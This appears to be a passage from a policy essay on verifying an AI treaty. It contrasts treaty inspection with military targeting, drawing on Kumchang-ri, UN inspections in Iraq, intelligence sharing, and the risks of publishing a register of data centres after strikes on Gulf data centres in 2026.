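Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This could help with sites like Minab if the software can read notes in other systems. But Central Command's officers reportedly bypassed the alerts they already had, and new alerts will work better only if they block approval of a target until someone has dealt with them.

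In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. It has not said whether it will rebuild the team it cut to one person, or who now has to correct an entry when an analyst notices a change.

Congress may force the release of more information. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft has similar language. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still ongoing, so the 30 days in the House version would not yet have begun.

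## How does treaty monitoring differ from military intelligence work?

A treaty inspector and a targeting officer may keep almost identical records of the same building's name, coordinates, owner and use. The inspector uses the record to check whether a government is keeping an agreement, while the officer uses it to decide what to attack and what to spare. Intelligence services do many other things, including checking treaties, but their work differs most from inspection when they choose targets.

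| | Treaty monitoring | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To check whether a state is keeping an agreement | To choose what to attack and what to spare |
| Access | Visits under agreed rules | Satellites, intercepted messages and informants, usually without a visit |
| Secrecy | The state knows what it has declared and usually hears what inspectors found | The other side does not know what the record contains |
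| Chance to correct the record | The state can explain, amend its declaration or invite another visit | Usually none before the strike |
| Standard of proof | A reasonable doubt can justify a visit, but an accusation needs evidence that other states can examine | High confidence, which the attacker judges alone |
| After an error | A corrected entry, and sometimes a diplomatic dispute | Deaths that nobody can reverse, and an inquiry by the attacker |

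An important practical difference is that states can correct the records used in treaty monitoring. China could have corrected the American entry for its Belgrade embassy with one telephone call, but it did not know the entry was wrong. A state that has declared its data centres can see the entries and has a reason to keep them accurate, because a mistake could look like cheating.

Giving a state time to explain also gives it time to hide things. If a monitor asked about 2,000 unexpected chips and allowed two weeks for a reply, the owner could move the chips before replying. It would be safer to visit first and ask for the explanation on the spot.

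### How certain to be before acting

Neither an inspector nor a targeting officer can be completely certain that a site is what it seems. Decision theory offers a simple rule for how certain each should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the site is what it seems, such as a secret data centre or an arms depot. Acting on a false alarm has one cost, and failing to act on a real site has another:

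Expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

Expected cost of not acting = *p* × C(miss)

Acting has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 (a wasted visit) | 20 (a secret site stays hidden) | 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 5% |
| Strike | 20 (an attack on a school or embassy) | 1 (one military target survives) | 20 ÷ 21 ≈ 95% |

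These illustrative costs show how the same record can be good enough for one use but not for another. For example, 60% confidence that a building is a secret data centre is ample reason to send inspectors but far from enough to justify a missile strike.

Age also makes a record too unreliable for a strike long before it is too unreliable for an inspection. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure of a building's use on the day of a check, and 3% of such buildings change use each year. After two years the record is 93% likely to be right, which is already too low for a strike. After seven years, the reported age of the images behind the Minab strike, it is 80% likely to be right. The record would remain good enough for an inspection for about a century.

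People who accept the rule can still disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. A president who believes that a factory makes nerve agent for terrorists, as American officials said of Al-Shifa, might also put the harm from a miss at 20, which would lower the threshold for a strike to 50%. Much of the argument about invading Iraq in 2003 was similar, since people who feared a catastrophic attack were willing to act on weaker evidence.

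The rule also leaves out any option besides acting and doing nothing. A government can often wait and buy a new satellite image, and the delay and expense are small compared with the harm from either mistake.

The rule selects too many sites when inspectors can make only a few visits. In the earlier example of a national search, about 9% of the flags were right, so every flagged building would pass the 5% test, but there were far too many to visit. A wasted visit would then delay a visit to a more likely site, in addition to the cost of the trip.

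### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had promised in the 1994 Agreed Framework not to build new reactors of the type it had used to make plutonium.

North Korea at first said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million for access, according to NTI, an American research organisation. The two governments reached a deal in March 1999 without a cash payment. The United States agreed to support a potato-growing project and continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association. After the inspection, the World Food Program and other bodies delivered 600,000 tons of food to the country, which NTI values at roughly $300 million.

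A team of 14 Americans examined the site from 20 to 22 May. Rubin (1999), in *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, reports that they measured and filmed all the underground areas and crossed the tunnels several times by routes they chose themselves. The digging was nearly complete, but almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and apparently no one had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the agreement. Reeker (2000), in *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, reports that a second team found the site unchanged a year later.

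American intelligence agencies were right that there was a large underground site, but the visitors found nothing to support the suspicion about its purpose. An attack would have destroyed empty tunnels and might have started a war.

The first visit to Kumchang-ri could not establish what North Korea had originally intended. The State Department said that construction was not far enough along for it to expect any relevant equipment. Critics argued that North Korea could still convert the tunnels later. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with a data hall that had power and cooling but no chips. They could report that it was empty on the day, and repeat visits, like the second one to Kumchang-ri, could keep that finding current.

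The visit may also have been expensive. If the food was payment for access, a 5% threshold would make sense only if missing a secret reactor would have cost the United States about $6 billion. That is plausible for a nuclear weapons programme, but paying as much to visit a small data centre would not be worthwhile. An AI agreement should therefore establish in advance the right to visit suspect sites, so that states don't have to negotiate over each one.

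### Inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission called UNSCOM carried out inspections until 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 until 18 March 2003, when it withdrew just before the American-led invasion. The IAEA inspected nuclear sites over the same period.

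| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical and biological weapons, missiles | Nuclear weapons |
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites visited | 411 | 148 |
| Sites not inspected before | 88 | 27 |

The inspectors found no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons ready for use and no sign that Iraq had restarted its programmes. They did find smaller violations, which the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists. Iraq had declared importing 131 engines for Volga missiles, but UNMOVIC put the total at 380. UNMOVIC also found 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical weapons, and supervised the destruction of 72 prohibited missiles.

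#### What the tips were worth

Blix later recalled that governments suggested about 100 sites to UNMOVIC and that the inspectors had time to visit about 30. In June 2003, he said they had found something at only three of the sites identified through intelligence, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

An article published by the IAEA quotes Blix listing the three finds as nuclear documents, missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. He later said that the inspectors had found the warheads on their own, at a site Iraq had declared, so the tips may have led to even fewer finds than he first suggested. He told PBS that at another site they found only conventional ammunition.

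Blix had expected to find weapons, but the failed tips made him sceptical in January 2003. Months later, according to Dawn, he said it was puzzling that a government could be completely sure the weapons existed yet have "zero certainty about where they are".

A rough calculation shows how much 30 visits without finding a prohibited weapon should have counted as evidence. If each tip had a 20% chance of leading to such weapons, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. At 5%, it would be about 21%. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a 20% success rate but consistent with a 5% one. This assumes that the visited sites were typical, the tips were independent, and inspectors would have recognised any weapons.

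Under the decision rule, tips that are right 5% of the time are worth a visit, but they are much too weak to support a war. Blix told NPR (2004) that anyone who sentences a country to war had "better have some evidence".

Nobody could be sure in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but inspecting the remaining 70 or so sites would not have helped the case for war. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that inspectors could have visited every suspected site if they had stayed, and would have found no such weapons because there were none.

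#### Missing does not mean hidden

The inspectors also compared what Iraq had produced with what it had used or destroyed, much as a monitor might compare chip production with the chips at known sites. They could not account for large amounts. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not prove they were gone.

Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, warned that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because it was missing from the accounts. A chip register could lead inspectors to the same mistake, because 5,000 chips that a company scrapped without a witness would look the same in it as 5,000 chips in a secret data centre.

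Inspectors can also miss a programme that does exist. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme from 1991 until 1995, when UNSCOM uncovered it after four years of inspections. A gap in the accounts is a good reason to keep looking, but on its own it cannot show where the missing items are or whether they still exist.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes "proving the negative" as a recipe for "unending inspections". An AI agreement could reduce this problem by specifying in advance what evidence would settle a question, such as witnessing the destruction of chips or searching a named building.

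#### The inspectors' own records

The UN inspectors also had trouble keeping records. UNMOVIC says that staff lost or misplaced some documents and that others were stolen, because neither commission had planned well enough for the volume of paper, photographs and samples. Later inspection teams relied on amateur photographs, some so poorly labelled that analysts could not tell what they showed.

UNSCOM teams sometimes arrived at what they thought was a new site and found that colleagues from another discipline inspected it regularly. Two teams also turned up at the same place at the same time. A shared register with a unique identifier for each site would have prevented some of this, if every team could see it.

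The inspections in Iraq are also an unusual model because the Security Council had given inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time, and American troops were gathering nearby. UNMOVIC thinks future inspectors are unlikely to have such powers. A monitor working under a voluntary AI treaty would probably visit fewer sites with more notice, and so learn less each month.

### Sharing intelligence with inspectors

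Inspectors don't use spies or intercept communications. National intelligence services do, and they could tell the inspectors of an AI treaty about a hidden data centre that satellites had missed. In DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*, the former UN weapons inspector Hans Blix said that satellites "see the roofs" but not what is under them. Despite his experience in Iraq, he wanted inspectors and intelligence services to cooperate more closely.

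Governments were slow to help inspectors in Iraq. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) says that it repeatedly asked states for information it could act on. States provided more towards the end of the inspections, but it was still limited. The Congressional Research Service's report *Iraq* mentions allegations that states did not share all the useful intelligence they had.

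#### Protecting the source

A government may hold back a tip because using it could expose the person who provided it. Suppose only six employees know about a locked hall at a data centre. If inspectors walk straight to the hall, the owner will have a short list of suspects.

Inspectors can make the source of a tip less obvious by visiting the hall in question as part of a full tour, or by visiting the site in the same week as several others chosen at random. Both take more time. They could also use the tip only to decide where to buy a satellite image or request electricity records, and then base their questions on the image or records.

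#### Bias and false evidence

Governments choose which intelligence to share with an inspectorate, and they will usually send more tips about rivals than about allies, and none about their own violations. An inspectorate that followed only these tips could be accurate about each site it inspected and still give a misleading picture of which countries were cheating. Regular random inspections of every member would help correct this.

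A tip may also be false. Several states gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq agreeing to buy uranium from Niger. The agency examined them with outside experts and concluded that they were forged. Hearing the claim from several governments had not made it more reliable, so inspectors need to know whether two tips have separate origins. Governments may refuse to tell them.

Hans Blix told the Security Council that inspectors had to base their reports on evidence they could examine themselves (*Report by Hans Blix*). This is a sensible standard for an accusation, because other states cannot judge whether a secret tip proves a violation. Such a tip can still be a reason to visit a building.

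#### Independence

UNSCOM depended on staff, equipment and images that governments provided. Iraq accused it of spying for the United States and barred its American employees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Such suspicions are sometimes justified, and they give a host country an excuse to refuse access.

UNMOVIC tried to avoid this. It hired most of its staff as UN employees, bought its own commercial satellite images, and allowed intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. A single office handled these tips, and the inspectors tried to confirm each one from an independent source. UNMOVIC acknowledged that governments may have sent less because they got little in return.

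The one-way rule seems worth adopting for an AI monitor despite its drawbacks. Inspectors would learn where a data centre's power enters and which hall holds its most important chips. If they passed those details to a member state, it could use them to plan an attack, and other countries would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any punishment when the same mechanism can both detect and punish violations. This would prevent one government from shutting down a rival's chips based on its own tip.

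### Is a public list of data centres a target list?

A public register could help an attacker, and data centres have already been attacked. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks and payment companies in the region reported disruption.

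A strike damaged a second Amazon site in Bahrain in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). By September, Amazon had still been unable to restore its services in Bahrain or parts of the UAE.

Some later claims are less certain. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. Amazon's Bahrain services were offline, but this was weak evidence of a strike because they had already been offline for months.

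Ukraine, like Iran, has attacked data centres. Its drones hit three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*. Those sites housed three supercomputers with American AI chips, which Russia would struggle to replace.

#### The case for restricting access

A good register would save an attacker a lot of work in ranking sites by computing capacity and choosing those that supplied a particular army or company. Details of substations and cooling equipment would be especially useful, because damage to either can stop a data centre even if the servers survive.

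Iran has shown interest in this kind of information. In March it published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, and it later threatened the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi. In November the Iranian agency Mehr News reviewed the Gulf states' AI projects country by country in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* and described them as potential targets if fighting resumed.

Identifying who uses a compute facility can also be dangerous. The Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment, and an American contractor said classified work stays in facilities inside the United States. A register that listed an army as a customer could give an attacker a reason to strike a building that also served hospitals and banks.

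Fear of attack is already affecting where companies build. The UAE is considering replacing its planned 5-gigawatt campus with a network of sites across the country, according to EnterpriseAM. That would make each site a less valuable target but give inspectors more places to visit. The draft AI agreement would instead gather chips in a few large facilities.

#### The case for openness

Secrecy does little to hide the largest sites. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, but Iran still hit several. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor, says in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that data centres are massive and hard to hide. A government able to strike them with missiles can also buy satellite images and read company announcements. None of these reports explains how Iran located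 the buildings, so they do not show whether a public database helped.

Openness also lets outsiders correct mistakes. If a secret list wrongly described Harrow Lane as a military computing centre, its owner would have no chance to object. Neighbours, journalists and former employees can also report that a site has changed, if they can see its entry in the register.

Declaring a site can also help protect it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites. Governments could make a similar promise about declared data centres. The promise would be weakest for sites that did military work, because an enemy could claim they had lost their protection.

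#### What to publish

The case for openness is strongest for basic facts about very large sites, such as the operator, approximate size and location, since an attacker can usually find these already. It is much weaker for small sites. A 1 MW data centre can look like a supermarket from above, so outsiders might know about it only from its entry in the register.

A sensible register could publish the basic facts about large sites and show only regional totals for small ones. Inspectors would need precise outlines and chip serial numbers for both. Details of power connections, security and individual customers should stay with the few people who need them for a particular check. Each owner should be able to see and challenge its entire entry, including the parts withheld from the public.
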